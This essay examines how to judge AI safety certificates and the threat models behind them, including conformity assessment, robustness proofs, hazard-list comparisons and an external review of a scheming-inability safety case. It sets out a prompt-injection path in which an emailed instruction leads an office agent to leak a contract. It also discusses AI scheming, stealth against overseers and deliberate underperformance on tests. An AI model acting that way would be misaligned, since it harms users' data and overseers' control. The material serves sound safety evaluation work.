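A Common Criteria evaluation gives a much more complete account of what is being claimed. The maker sets out the threats in a document called a security target, which names the exact version of the product. The document describes each threat in terms of an attacker, something worth protecting and a harmful action. It also lists assumptions about the surroundings, such as that administrators are competent and honest or that the device stands in a locked room. Evaluators check that the document gives a countermeasure for every listed threat, either in the product or in its surroundings. They then examine the product and try to break into it, with more effort at the higher levels of the scheme.

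The scheme takes the description of the security problem as its starting point and does not evaluate how that description was produced. Shared threat lists, called protection profiles, are a partial safeguard. Governments and industry groups write them for a whole type of product, so a maker who follows one can't quietly drop an inconvenient threat. But if the profile doesn't fit the way people use the product, every certificate based on it has the same gap.

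Microsoft's Windows 2000, for example, received a Common Criteria certificate in 2002, at the fourth of the scheme's seven levels. The protection profile behind the certificate assumed a well-managed group of users who meant no harm, and break-in attempts that were accidental or casual. It was explicitly labeled unsuitable where determined attackers were a concern. Many buyers ran Windows 2000 on computers connected to the internet, and in August 2003 the Blaster worm spread through machines running it and its successor, Windows XP. The certificate remained accurate, and anyone who looked up its assumptions could have seen that they didn't describe the internet. With EUCLEAK, by contrast, evaluators missed a way to carry out a threat on their list.

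The level number did not help either, because it measures how thoroughly the evaluators worked on the stated problem. Evaluators who tested the same product more thoroughly against the same profile would still have assumed friendly users.

### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" AI systems to assess them before putting them on the market. These systems are either for sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring, education, biometrics and policing, or part of products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices.

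Who assesses an AI system depends on its use. The European Commission's *Article 43* gives the rules as they stood before the 2026 amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. If the maker of a biometric system has fully applied the official standards, it may either assess the system itself or use a notified body. Otherwise it must use a notified body. For all the other sensitive uses, the maker does the assessment. AI in products such as machinery goes through the existing procedure for that product, often with a notified body.

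*Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, makes the maker responsible for every step of the self-assessment. The maker verifies its own quality management, examines its own technical documents and decides whether the system complies. Authorities can ask to see the documents later, but the maker needn't publish them, so a buyer may have to negotiate to see the threat model.

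A notified body can do much more. According to Locherer and colleagues, it examines the technical documents for AI safety components, can obtain the data and the model, and can demand further evidence. With that access it could find out, for example, whether a camera's test videos included anyone in a wheelchair. But it may not do so. Locherer and colleagues find that notified bodies have no agreed, systematic method for assessing such AI, although they have one for conventional software. They also relay a warning that there may be too few notified bodies for the job.

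The office agent would probably not count as high-risk in ordinary use, but it probably would if the company started using it to rank job applicants. Even then, Article 43 would not require anyone outside the seller to assess it.

#### The missing standards

In principle, official standards could make up for some of this by setting out how makers should look for hazards. European standards bodies write "harmonised standards" at the European Commission's request. The Commission reviews the finished text and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The law then presumes that a maker who follows the standard meets the matching legal requirement.

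These standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission requested them in May 2023 and that the standards bodies missed both the original deadline of April 2025 and the extended deadline of August 2025. The first harmonised standard, EN 18286, took effect in October 2026, and the rest were still in development that month. The Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models, such as the language model inside the office agent.

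EN 18286 changes little for someone judging a threat model, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), from the two standards bodies that wrote the standard, announces that it "changes everything". The standard covers the quality management of organisations that provide AI systems. As Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains, a maker who follows it is presumed to conform with Article 17 of the Act, which covers quality management. The presumption doesn't extend to whether the maker has found the right hazards.

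Two of the unfinished standards come closer. The first, on risk management, describes a process in which the maker identifies hazards, estimates and evaluates the risks, controls them and monitors the controls, according to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management (CEN/CENELEC JTC21)*. Germany's standards institute, DIN, adds in its entry for the same draft, *AI Risk Management*, that makers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk but that the draft specifies no acceptable levels. A maker could therefore follow the process and still settle on a level of risk that its customers would reject. This is hard to avoid in a standard that has to cover both exam marking and border control, so a buyer has to ask for the criteria as well as the certificate.

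The second draft is on cybersecurity. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* lists the attacks the draft addresses, including tampering with training data or ready-made components, attacks on confidentiality, and inputs designed to make the model err. An instruction hidden in an email is arguably such an input. If the final version keeps this list, makers who follow it will at least have to consider some threats they didn't choose themselves.

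CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure to speed up standards. If the first round of consultation on a draft goes well, the standards bodies skip the final vote and deal with the comments in the next edition. A standard may therefore be published without covering a hazard that a reviewer pointed out. The process is also hard for outsiders to follow. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, presses the Commission to make it more open.

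The legal requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these dates don't depend on whether the standards are ready, so some makers may have to assess their hazards without a standard.

The Act deals sensibly with expiry. Under Article 43, a substantial modification requires a new assessment, even if the same customer goes on using the system. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the maker described in advance are exempt. A buyer of such a system should ask for that description, since it sets how far the system may come to differ from what the assessor examined.

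### How randomised smoothing produces a certificate

Mathematical robustness certificates state their threat far more exactly than the others do. The guarantee in the first section was that a classifier's answer stays the same for every change to its input smaller than some limit. Randomised smoothing finds that limit for a real classifier, however large or complicated. Two earlier groups had proved weaker guarantees for the method before Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) named it and proved the version described here in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

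The method starts with any image classifier, *f*. To label a picture, it makes many copies, adds random noise to every colour value in each copy, has *f* label them all, and picks the most common label. This procedure is a new, "smoothed" classifier, *g*. The certificate applies only to *g*, so a developer who certifies *g* but ships *f*, perhaps because *f* is faster, has shipped an uncertified classifier.

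A small alteration can't easily swing the vote, because the noise is much larger than the alteration. Noisy copies of the altered picture look almost the same as noisy copies of the original, so *f* can't treat the two groups very differently, and a big majority for one label survives. How big an alteration it survives depends on the size of the majority and the strength of the noise:

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

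- $R$ is the certified radius. Every altered picture whose distance from the original is less than $R$ gets the same label from $g$.
- $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, which follows a bell curve.
- $p_A$ is the probability that $f$ gives a noisy copy the most common label, A.
- $p_B$ is the probability that $f$ gives it the second most common label, B.
- $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard bell curve's cumulative distribution function, and it converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, 99 per cent of the curve lies below the point 2.326 standard deviations above the average, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is about 2.326. By symmetry, $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is about −2.326.

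To find the distance between two pictures, take the difference in each colour value, square it, add up all the squares and take the square root. Suppose colour values run from 0 to 1, the noise is $\sigma = 0.5$, and $f$ gives label A to 99 per cent of the noisy copies and label B to the other 1 per cent. Then

$$R = \frac{0.5}{2}\,(2.326 + 2.326) \approx 1.16$$

Cohen and colleagues illustrate a radius of 1.0 using the usual 0 to 255 scale for pixel values. Within that radius, an attacker could change one pixel by 255, ten pixels by 80 each, or a thousand pixels by 8 each.

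The proof rests on a worst case. With two labels, Cohen and colleagues consider every classifier that gives A to at least a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies, and look for the one that abandons A fastest as the picture changes. If $\delta$ is the change and $\|\delta\|_2$ its size, A's share under this worst classifier falls to

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ converts standard deviations back into a probability. In the example, a change of size 1 cuts A's share from 99 to about 63 per cent, which still wins the vote. At 1.16 the share reaches 50 per cent and the guarantee stops. Any real classifier with the same starting share does at least as well, so nobody needs to know how it works inside. For AI that is a rare advantage.

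Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a large neural network, so the method estimates it from a sample and uses a cautious lower bound. If 688 noisy copies all get the same label, $p_A$ is at least 0.99 with 99.9 per cent confidence. The certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong, which its user can reduce by taking more samples.

The protection reduces accuracy. Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Their best classifier for a radius of 1.0 labelled 57 per cent of the pictures correctly, and labelled 37 per cent both correctly and with a certificate for that radius. For a radius of 3.0 they needed more noise, and the figures fell to 44 and 12 per cent. Later methods have improved on these results, but stronger noise still makes pictures harder to recognise.

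#### A slightly brighter picture

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 in all. Suppose someone brightens every one of them by 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. Nobody would see the difference, but the distance from the original is

$$\frac{\sqrt{150{,}528}}{255} \approx 1.52$$

This is more than 1.16, so the certificate doesn't cover the brighter picture.

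The label would not necessarily change. In the worst case, A's share would fall to about 24 per cent and A would lose the vote, but the worst-case classifier is artificial. A classifier that has learned from ordinary photographs will very likely give the same answer when the picture is slightly brighter. The certificate provides no information either way. A better proof could not extend it to this change using the same two probabilities, because Cohen and colleagues show that for any change larger than $R$, some classifier with those probabilities would switch its answer. Someone who cares about this change can brighten the picture and run the classifier again.

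### The dispute over robustness certificates

Cullen and colleagues accept the mathematics. Their main objection is that a wrong label can also be certified, which matters most in daily use. Researchers can report that 37 per cent of pictures were correctly labelled and certified because they know what is in every picture, but the operator of a classifier in daily use does not have that information.

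A defender of the method can fairly reply that if *g* labels the untouched picture correctly with a radius of 1.16, an attacker who makes a smaller change can't cause a wrong label. Cullen and colleagues agree that the label stays constant if the attacker is known to keep within the limit. But the operator never sees the original picture, so can't measure how much the attacker changed it. The certificate is most useful where something else restricts the attacker, such as a sealed camera that limits how much anyone can alter the image.

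The choice of distance is a further weakness. An attacker may prefer to make a tiny change everywhere, and so care about the largest change to any single value instead of the total. Cullen and colleagues give a formula for converting a certificate from one measure to the other. By that formula, the example's radius of 1.16 protects against such an attacker only up to about 0.003 per value, or roughly three quarters of one brightness step, which is slightly too little to cover the brightened picture.

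Defenders can respond by making certificates for other threats. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) extends randomised smoothing beyond Gaussian noise on images and applies it to attackers who corrupt the labels in the training data. Cullen and colleagues mention work on text and other sequences, where distance is the number of edits. This is progress, but each new certificate covers a threat that somebody has already thought of.

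Publishing the radius may also help attackers, because they can skip the region where no successful alteration exists and search elsewhere. Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. This is odd, since the usual purpose of a certificate is to reassure strangers.

They also consider the objection that partial protection is still protection. They concede this but still worry about complacent deployers, and they offer no study of deployers to support that worry. The defenders' main argument has better evidence. Cohen and colleagues recall that researchers proposed many defences without proofs, and that stronger attacks then broke many of them. A proof rules this out for one kind of attack, however narrow.

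Suppose a carmaker buys a road-sign reader with such certificates. It can fill in the "threats covered" part of the claim sentence to two decimal places, but it has to write "not stated" for the use and the harm. The theorem is about whether the reader's labels stay the same, and the carmaker needs to know how often the car will drive past a stop sign.

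## Estimating how many threats the analysis missed

The "threats covered" part of the claim sentence comes from a list someone wrote, and the buyer needs to know roughly how much that list leaves out. Nobody can count threats that nobody has thought of, but researchers have sometimes given the same system to several teams and compared the results, which at least shows how much one team misses that another finds.

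### How much analysts miss

STRIDE, which Microsoft developed, is one of the most widely used methods for listing security threats. Analysts draw a diagram of the system's users, programs and stored data, and the data that flows between them. For each part, they consider up to six kinds of threat: someone could pretend to be somebody else, alter data, deny having done something, see private information, put the system out of action or gain rights they shouldn't have. A catalogue breaks these down into concrete threats, so analysts work from something like a checklist.

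In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen had 57 master's students in computer science apply the technique to an online publishing system for newspapers. The students worked in 14 teams, spread over three years. Security experts decided which threats in the catalogue applied to the system and then marked the teams' reports.

| | Years 1 and 2 | Year 3 |
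|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 4 |
| Correct threats found per hour | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Listed threats that were wrong | 19% | 24% |
| Applicable threats overlooked | 64% | 69% |

In year 3 the system also had login and access controls, which made it more complicated to analyse. Results varied widely between teams. One found 53 threats and missed 2, although it also listed 15 wrong ones, while another found 8 and missed 52. Teams that spent more hours did not reliably find more. In the first two years, students typically rated each step as easy or of normal difficulty, and they seemed not to realise how much they had overlooked. The teams that found the most threats in those years tended to rate the search as harder, so an analyst's confidence is poor evidence that a list is complete.

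These students overlooked threats in a catalogue they had in front of them. The figures don't measure how many threats were missing from the catalogue. But these were students with a deadline, and the method did help them. Before using STRIDE, the year 3 teams assumed that users would log in somehow. Afterwards they also considered that a fake site might pose as the publisher.

Professionals did better in an experiment by Dstl, the UK defence ministry's research laboratory, and Adelard, a safety consultancy. *Measuring Hazard Identification*, by Caseley, Guerra and Froome, describes the experiment, which used a competition where the ministry paid two contractors to develop rival designs for the same vehicle-mounted equipment. Both worked from the same requirements and safety standard, and put in almost the same number of hours. Independent safety auditors compared the contractors' hazard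 lists halfway through and at the end. A different auditor did the second comparison, without seeing the results of the first.

Halfway through, one contractor had listed 45 hazards and the other 33, but only 22 appeared on both lists. By the end they had 40 and 41, with 35 in common, so each list still lacked five or six hazards that were on the other. Differences between the designs explained some of the mismatches, but the hazards that only one contractor listed included ordinary ones such as excessive vibration and inadequate ventilation. The contractors also disagreed about severity. For two of the 35 shared hazards, one contractor expected negligible harm and the other a catastrophe. Most of the disagreements about severity had a reasonable explanation, such as more toxic materials in one of the designs.

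Chemical engineers have a similar problem with hazard and operability studies (HAZOPs). A HAZOP team goes through a plant section by section and asks what could cause a deviation, such as too much pressure or no flow, and what would follow. In *PHAs at Identical Plants*, a conference paper for the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, Schmidt and Herbig (2019) compared HAZOPs for two processes, each run at several sites. A hazard was as likely to appear in only one site's study as in every site's study.

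For a rough idea of how bad that is, suppose there were four identical sites and every team had the same chance of finding every hazard. Exactly one team finding a hazard would be as likely as all four finding it if that chance were about 61 per cent, which means each team would miss around four hazards in ten. The chance is close to 60 per cent for three or five sites too. The real miss rate may well be lower because, as Schmidt and Herbig acknowledge, "identical" plants rarely are identical, and some hazards probably existed at only one site.

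The Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that runs HAZOP studies, reports much better results. It says it had two equally expert teams study the same unit at several sites. Their findings reportedly overlapped by 80 per cent, and each team missed only 5 per cent of the major accident scenarios the other found. The consultancy gives no supporting data, doesn't define "overlap" and has a commercial interest in reporting good results. Its figures could still be right for HAZOP at its best, since it insists on an experienced leader, expert members and accurate drawings.

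The same consultancy also claims that most HAZOP studies skip or neglect startup, shutdown and maintenance, and that 70 to 80 per cent of major accidents happen during such non-routine work. If two teams both leave out this work, their hazard lists can agree perfectly and still miss the causes of most major accidents.

### Threats that somebody ruled out

Analysts can miss a threat because they never think of it, or because they decide it doesn't matter. The second kind of miss is easier to check, since analysts often write down the assumption behind the decision.

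Van Landuyt and Joosen (2021), in *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling*, collected 640 assumptions from 96 threat models of one system, a service that delivers invoices and payslips. Students made 91 of the models and experts made five. Both groups used assumptions mainly to exclude threats from the analysis, as did 58 per cent of the students' assumptions and 74 per cent of the experts', although the experts made only 38. Most of the others explained why a threat was relevant or how urgent it was.

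A typical exclusion, "Encryption keys are stored safely", removes every threat that begins with a stolen key. In about 70 per cent of their assumptions, the students stated a condition like this without saying what followed from it. If somebody later finds the keys in a shared folder, nobody can tell from such a document which threats to bring back.

Excluding threats is often reasonable. In the newspaper study, applying the whole catalogue to every part of a team's diagram would have produced 214 threats on average, and no team had time for that. Van Landuyt and Joosen also judged only 6.5 per cent of the students' assumptions implausible, one of them being that a payslip contains nothing very sensitive. But a plausible assumption can still be false in a particular office. The reader of a certificate should therefore check each one:

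1. Copy out every assumption in the threat model, including phrases such as "out of scope", "trusted" and "unlikely".
2. Next to each one, write down the threats that it removes.
3. Ask what supports it. A test, a record or an enforceable contract counts as support, but the issuer's confidence doesn't.
4. Go round the diagram of the system and mark every input, user and mode of operation that no threat mentions. Somebody has excluded these too, perhaps without noticing.
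5. Put back every threat whose exclusion has no support.

The office agent's threat model does badly on this check. The last row of the table is a new invented detail.

| Exclusion | Threats it removes | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Staff cancel wrong instructions in time | Nearly all harm from mistaken instructions | None |
| Staff are experienced | Mistakes typical of new staff | None |
| Incoming email (not written down) | Instructions from outsiders | None |
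| Files from suppliers (not written down) | Instructions hidden in a price list | None |

Someone who reads only the stated assumptions would find the first two. The reader finds the others in step 4, by asking who can write to each place the agent reads from. For exclusions that remain after the check, Van Landuyt and Joosen point to an existing template that also records how to verify the assumption, what happens if it is wrong and who will follow it up.

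### The two-team estimate

Checking exclusions cannot find a threat that nobody thought of. But capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals, gives a rough idea of how many such threats there are. To estimate the number of fish in a pond, biologists catch some, tag them, put them back and later catch some more. If half of the second catch have tags, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish. Caseley and colleagues applied the method to the contractors' hazard lists, treating one list as the tagged fish and the other as the second catch.

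Suppose two teams separately list threats to the office agent. Team A finds 20, team B finds 18, and 12 appear on both lists. Team B has therefore found 12 of team A's 20 threats, or 60 per cent. If it finds 60 per cent of all threats, then its 18 are 60 per cent of the total, which must be 30. In general,

$$N = \frac{n_A \times n_B}{m} = \frac{20 \times 18}{12} = 30$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of threats that the teams find, $m$ is the number on both lists and $N$ is the estimated total. The two lists together contain 26 different threats, so about 4 are still missing.

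If only 6 threats appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 18 / 6 = 60. The teams have found 32 between them, so about 28 are missing. The estimate becomes less precise as the overlap shrinks. The usual formula for sampling error gives a standard deviation of about 3 threats in the first case and about 13 in the second. The second result therefore strongly suggests that many threats are missing, but the number is uncertain.

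For the defence contractors, the formula gives a total of 67.5 hazards halfway through, when they had found 56 between them. At the end it gives 46.9, when they had found 46. Taken literally, the final estimate means that less than one hazard was left to find, which is hard to believe.

It can be hard to tell whether two entries describe the same hazard. One contractor listed "human error" where the other listed a stressful workplace, inadequate training and inadequate manuals. One wrote "exposure to excessive noise" and the other "high audible noise level", which look the same, but the second could also cover an enemy hearing the vehicle. Every doubtful match that an auditor accepts lowers the estimate. If 3 of the 12 matches in the office example are wrong, the estimated total rises from 30 to 40. One auditor in the defence study may have accepted doubtful matches more readily than the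 other, which could account for some of the apparent improvement.

### Why the estimate is usually too low

A more serious problem is that the formula assumes team B is as likely to find a threat team A missed as one it found. This is rarely true, because some threats are much easier than others for any team to find.

Suppose there are 40 threats. Twenty are easy, and each team has a 90 per cent chance of finding any one of them. The other twenty are hard, and the chance is only 10 per cent. On average each team lists 20 threats, 18 of them easy, and about 16.4 appear on both lists. The formula then gives a total of 20 × 20 / 16.4, or about 24.4. Together the teams find 23.6 different threats on average, so the estimate implies that they have missed about one, when they have actually missed about 16.

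The fault is easier to see if the formula is written another way:

$$N = n_A + \frac{n_B - m}{q}$$

Here $q$ is the chance that team B finds a threat that team A missed. Team B's list contains $n_B - m$ such threats, so dividing that number by $q$ gives the total number that team A missed. The simple estimate implicitly sets $q$ equal to the fraction of team A's threats that team B also found. In the imaginary case, that fraction is 82 per cent, but the true $q$ is 18 per cent.

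Nobody can work out $q$ from the two lists, but it is easy to try several values. For the office agent, team B found 6 threats that team A missed:

| Chance that team B finds a threat team A missed | Estimated total | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (the simple estimate) | 30 | 4 |
| 40% | 35 | 9 |
| 20% | 50 | 24 |

An issuer who uses the method should publish a range like this instead of a single number. In *Capture-Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses*, Boden applied the method to two sets of Californian injury records and did a sensitivity analysis for similar reasons. The sources might not have been independent, and some records might have been wrongly matched.

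The estimate doesn't count a type of threat that both teams overlook entirely. Suppose both teams consist of the seller's testers, who think only about careless employees. Neither team lists any threats from hostile email, so the counts stay at 20, 18 and 12, and the estimate stays at 30 no matter how many ways in outsiders have.

The estimate can also be far too high if one team looks only for attackers and the other only for accidents, because their lists will hardly overlap. With no overlap at all, the estimate is infinite. For someone deciding whether to rely on a certificate, an overestimate is safer than an underestimate because it leads to more searching. A low estimate should reassure a buyer only if there is good reason to think the teams tended to miss different threats.

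### Choosing teams that differ

Two teams from the same company tend to share training, habits and a view of what the product is for, which has been a weakness of AI red-teaming. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) found that developers did most of the red-teaming of the leading general-purpose models themselves, and that red teams could omit important considerations. People later bypassed chat systems' safeguards in ways the developers' own tests had apparently missed.

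Using different methods helps, as does using different people. In *Results Matter*, MacGregor compared HAZOP studies of oil and gas facilities with a rival method that he promotes. In the first two cases, HAZOP listed 58 and 67 possible causes of trouble, while his method listed 93 and 119. MacGregor has a stake in the result, and a longer list isn't always better. The comparison is more useful for showing that each method found causes the other missed. The first HAZOP left out every failure that affects a whole site, such as a power cut. But its team included people who worked at the facility, and they raised five causes that MacGregor couldn't have found in the drawings, related to things like where equipment stood and how it was maintained.

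*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) recommends adding AI experts to ordinary cybersecurity red teams, because AI fails in ways that other software doesn't. For the office agent, team A might combine a security engineer with someone who knows how language models misread instructions, and use STRIDE. Team B might be an office manager, a fraud investigator and a recent temp, who start from the harm ("a rival has our contract") and work backwards to how it could happen. Experience doesn't guarantee that an analyst will find more hazards. Caseley and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the most experienced analyst found the fewest in one case.

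Both teams should cover the whole system, with the same documents and a similar amount of time. They shouldn't discuss the analysis with each other, work from the same catalogue of threats or ask the same chatbot for ideas. Each team submits its list before seeing the other's, and a third person matches the entries using rules everyone agreed on beforehand. A buyer who can't afford two teams can write a list before opening the certificate issuer's, much as reviewers of a Google DeepMind model drew up their own list of risk pathways.

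### How far the evidence carries over to AI

None of these studies concerned AI, so "64 per cent overlooked" should not be quoted as the miss rate for an AI threat model. Professionals may do much better than students, but the evidence is thin. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) also used students, 45 in total, and measured how many correct and incorrect threats they listed, but not how many they overlooked. The paper also mentions a study of 25 practitioners, using a different method, that reported very high accuracy. That is encouraging, but a list with no incorrect threats can still omit many real ones.

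The problem is probably harder for AI than for the chemical plants. A plant has a finite number of pipes and valves, drawings of them all, and one main hazard, the release of dangerous material. A language model has no such drawings. Some of its failures appear only in rare situations, and *From Firewalls to Frontiers* acknowledges that it is often unclear how to look for them. The comparison works better for a deployed system such as the office agent, whose inputs and permissions fit in a one-page diagram, and worst for a bare model with no stated use.

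The fish-pond method also assumes that no new fish arrive between the two catches. But new threats to AI systems appear constantly, with each new model version and each new trick that attackers publish. Both teams therefore have to study the same version at about the same time, and their estimate no longer applies once the model changes.

Even so, AI developers could use such an estimate. According to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), AI red-teaming seems to aim at covering a system's entire "harm surface" but lacks a coherent theoretical foundation. Without an estimate of the total number of threats, nobody can say how much of that surface a red team has covered. Developers who already employ several red teams could get a first estimate with little extra work by comparing the teams' findings, though none seem to have published such an estimate. They would have to group the findings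 first, because a thousand prompts that exploit the same weakness are one threat.

They should also count the most severe threats separately, because finding 29 of 30 threats offers little reassurance if the missed one is the hostile email. The separate count will be smaller, so the estimate will be rougher. The teams also have to agree on which threats are severe, and the two defence contractors often disagreed about that.

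## Testing whether the threat model is true

Two teams can agree on every threat and still be wrong about how one of those threats leads to harm. Boeing had listed the hazard behind the 737 MAX crashes but misjudged how pilots would respond to it. A reader can often test such causal claims without access to the system.

The issuer of a safety certificate usually argues that a harm can't happen without a certain earlier event, and that this event won't happen. Testing whether the event will happen can take months. The claim that the harm requires the event is much easier to refute, because a single case of the harm without the event is enough.

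Suppose the seller of the office agent now accepts that hostile email is a threat and adds this path to its threat model:

1. An outsider emails an instruction to the agent.
2. The agent mistakes it for a request from its own user.
3. The agent opens a confidential contract.
4. The agent sends the contract to the outsider as an attachment.

The seller blocks attachments to outside addresses and claims that contracts can no longer leak. But someone at the buyer's firm remembers a colleague who leaked a price by pasting two paragraphs of a contract into a reply. Because that leak involved no attachment, the buyer knows without running any tests that the harm doesn't need step 4.

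The same search works on other threat models:

1. Write out the path, one event per line.
2. Mark every event that the issuer treats as necessary. Phrases such as "requires", "only if" and "would need to" give these away.
3. Look for cases in which the harm happened without that event. Cases involving people or ordinary software count too, if the claim is about safeguards that apply to them as well.
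4. Check that each case really fits. The harm must have been large enough, the safeguards comparable and the event truly absent.
5. If a case passes, the issuer has to withdraw the claim, narrow it or add a safeguard.

Finding no such case is weaker evidence, and depends on who looked and where.

### DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best public example of this kind of test concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model from Google DeepMind. In 2025 Phuong and colleagues at the company published a safety case arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers didn't intend. Six outsiders reviewed it the following year. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, describe an argument with two premises:

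- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both top human-level stealth and at least basic situational awareness. Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness is knowledge of what the model is and where it is running, and the ability to use that knowledge.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two.

With $H$ for severe harm, $S$ for stealth and $A$ for situational awareness, the argument is

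$$H \Rightarrow (S \land A), \qquad \neg S \lor \neg A, \qquad \text{therefore } \neg H$$

The argument is valid. DeepMind supported the second premise with experiments in which the model did badly at tasks that require stealth or awareness. Those experiments cannot show that the first premise, the threat model, is true. If severe harm requires less stealth than DeepMind assumed, a model could fail every stealth task and still be dangerous.

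The reviewers acknowledge that DeepMind's argument has an advantage. Nobody knows how to prove that a model's aims are good, and the argument doesn't need such a proof because it covers a model whose aims are bad.

DeepMind set the threshold at top human level by comparing the model with its employees. It reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company, so a model under similar oversight would have to be about as skilled as those people to do either. In the diagram of the safety case, this reasoning became the claim that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm.

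### Severe harm without stealth

Barrett and colleagues looked for people who had caused severe harm under ordinary oversight without exceptional stealth. DeepMind had left the threshold for "severe" to society, so the team set it at more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

The first case is CrowdStrike, a security company that sent out a faulty update on 19 July 2024 and crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The second is Knight Capital, an American trading firm that deployed faulty code on 1 August 2012, sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Each company made one bad change that its ordinary controls failed to stop, and nobody was hiding anything in either case.

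Knight Capital's loss is less than half of the reviewers' threshold, so it fails the fourth step of the search. CrowdStrike passes, since the reviewers put the losses in the United Kingdom alone at $2 billion or more. The article they cite gives "up to £2.3bn", which is an upper estimate, but the worldwide total must have been higher than the British one.

Both cases were accidents, but they are still relevant to DeepMind's argument. A defender of DeepMind could object that the argument is about sabotage, and that a saboteur has to avoid suspicion in a way that someone who makes an honest mistake does not. However, a colleague who approves a faulty change without spotting the fault might also approve it if the fault were deliberate. The reviewers also asked DeepMind about its main claim before they started, and understood that the company had worded it broadly on purpose. The claim assumed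 that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming, so it covers accidents too.

The reviewers also mention Société Générale in passing, but the case deserves more attention because the harm was deliberate. The French bank lost about €4.9 billion in 2008, well above the threshold, after one of its traders built up huge unauthorised positions and hid them with fictitious trades. He may have had top human-level stealth, though, since he deceived the bank's controls for many months.

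Together, these cases refute the general claim that default oversight prevents severe harm. They don't refute the narrower claim that Google's oversight would prevent it, since Google may supervise its systems better than CrowdStrike or Knight Capital did. But readers can't compare the companies' oversight, because DeepMind didn't specify who reviews the model's work, how quickly they can step in or who can shut the model down.

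### Following the citations

A reader can also check whether the sources cited for a necessary step support it. In its diagram, DeepMind labelled the support for its claim about human oversight "threat modelling and examples". Barrett and colleagues found no formal threat modelling, worked examples or case studies in the paper, only a short paragraph comparing the model with employees, which they call "an intuitive analogy".

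The analogy between AI systems and employees holds only if oversight has prevented severe harm by employees in the past, developers watch AI systems at least as closely as they watch staff, and AI systems resemble people in the ways that matter for oversight. DeepMind itself listed reasons to doubt the second and third conditions. For example, a model can produce more code than people have time to read, and commercial pressure may lead a developer to supervise it less.

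The case for situational awareness had a different label, "expert consensus". It cited two works for the claim that severe harm requires such awareness. One describes how a misaligned model might deceive its developers, but doesn't say how much awareness the model would need. The other also discusses failures that require no awareness, such as a model learning to exploit flaws in how its developers reward it. The reviewers conclude that these sources support the weaker claim that awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety.

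### Defeaters and counter-cases

The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method that Bloomfield and Rushby developed for building and criticising safety cases. Its central tool is the defeater, a specific reason why a step in the argument may fail. Some defeaters rebut a claim, as the CrowdStrike example does. Others undercut the evidence without showing that the claim is false. For example, a model might deliberately do badly in a test, which would make its low score weak evidence of its abilities.

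Developers of a safety case are supposed to deal with every defeater. They can answer it, change the argument, or keep it as a residual doubt, with an estimate of the risk and a reason for accepting it. The reviewers listed 20 defeaters, 10 of which DeepMind had already named in its own paper. DeepMind called those 10 important but expected its conclusion to hold for the near future, without estimating the risk that remained.

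The reviewers want developers to show that a model lacks both stealth and awareness, whereas DeepMind needed to show only that it lacked one of the two. This change would make the argument much stronger, because if the threat model is wrong about one ability, the lack of the other may still prevent the harm.

Reviewers can also build a counter-case, which is a structured argument that the safety case hasn't established its conclusion. It doesn't have to show that the system will cause harm. Barrett and colleagues wrote three:

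- **The tests can't carry the conclusion.** Among other problems, nine of the eleven awareness tasks depended on whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file.
- **The case relies on human oversight without justifying it.** Reviewers get tired, work under time pressure and come to trust a system that usually performs well.
- **DeepMind offered evidence only about the product.** A developer also needs to show that it controls changes to the model, protects its testing tools and gives somebody the authority to stop a deployment.

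The reviewers also drew up their own paths to harm, including three that start with a mistake by an employee. In one, a coding assistant changes some settings, an employee approves the change, and cloud services fail for hospitals and airlines. In another, a researcher tests a model in an environment that isn't properly sealed off. The reviewers judged that stealth and awareness would help a model along these paths but weren't necessary. They rated all three paths moderately plausible without extra precautions, based on opinion rather than measurement.

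### How strongly the tests supported each claim

Barrett and colleagues then graded the test results by asking, for each claim, whether the results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They considered reporting numbers but decided that numbers would be too subjective.

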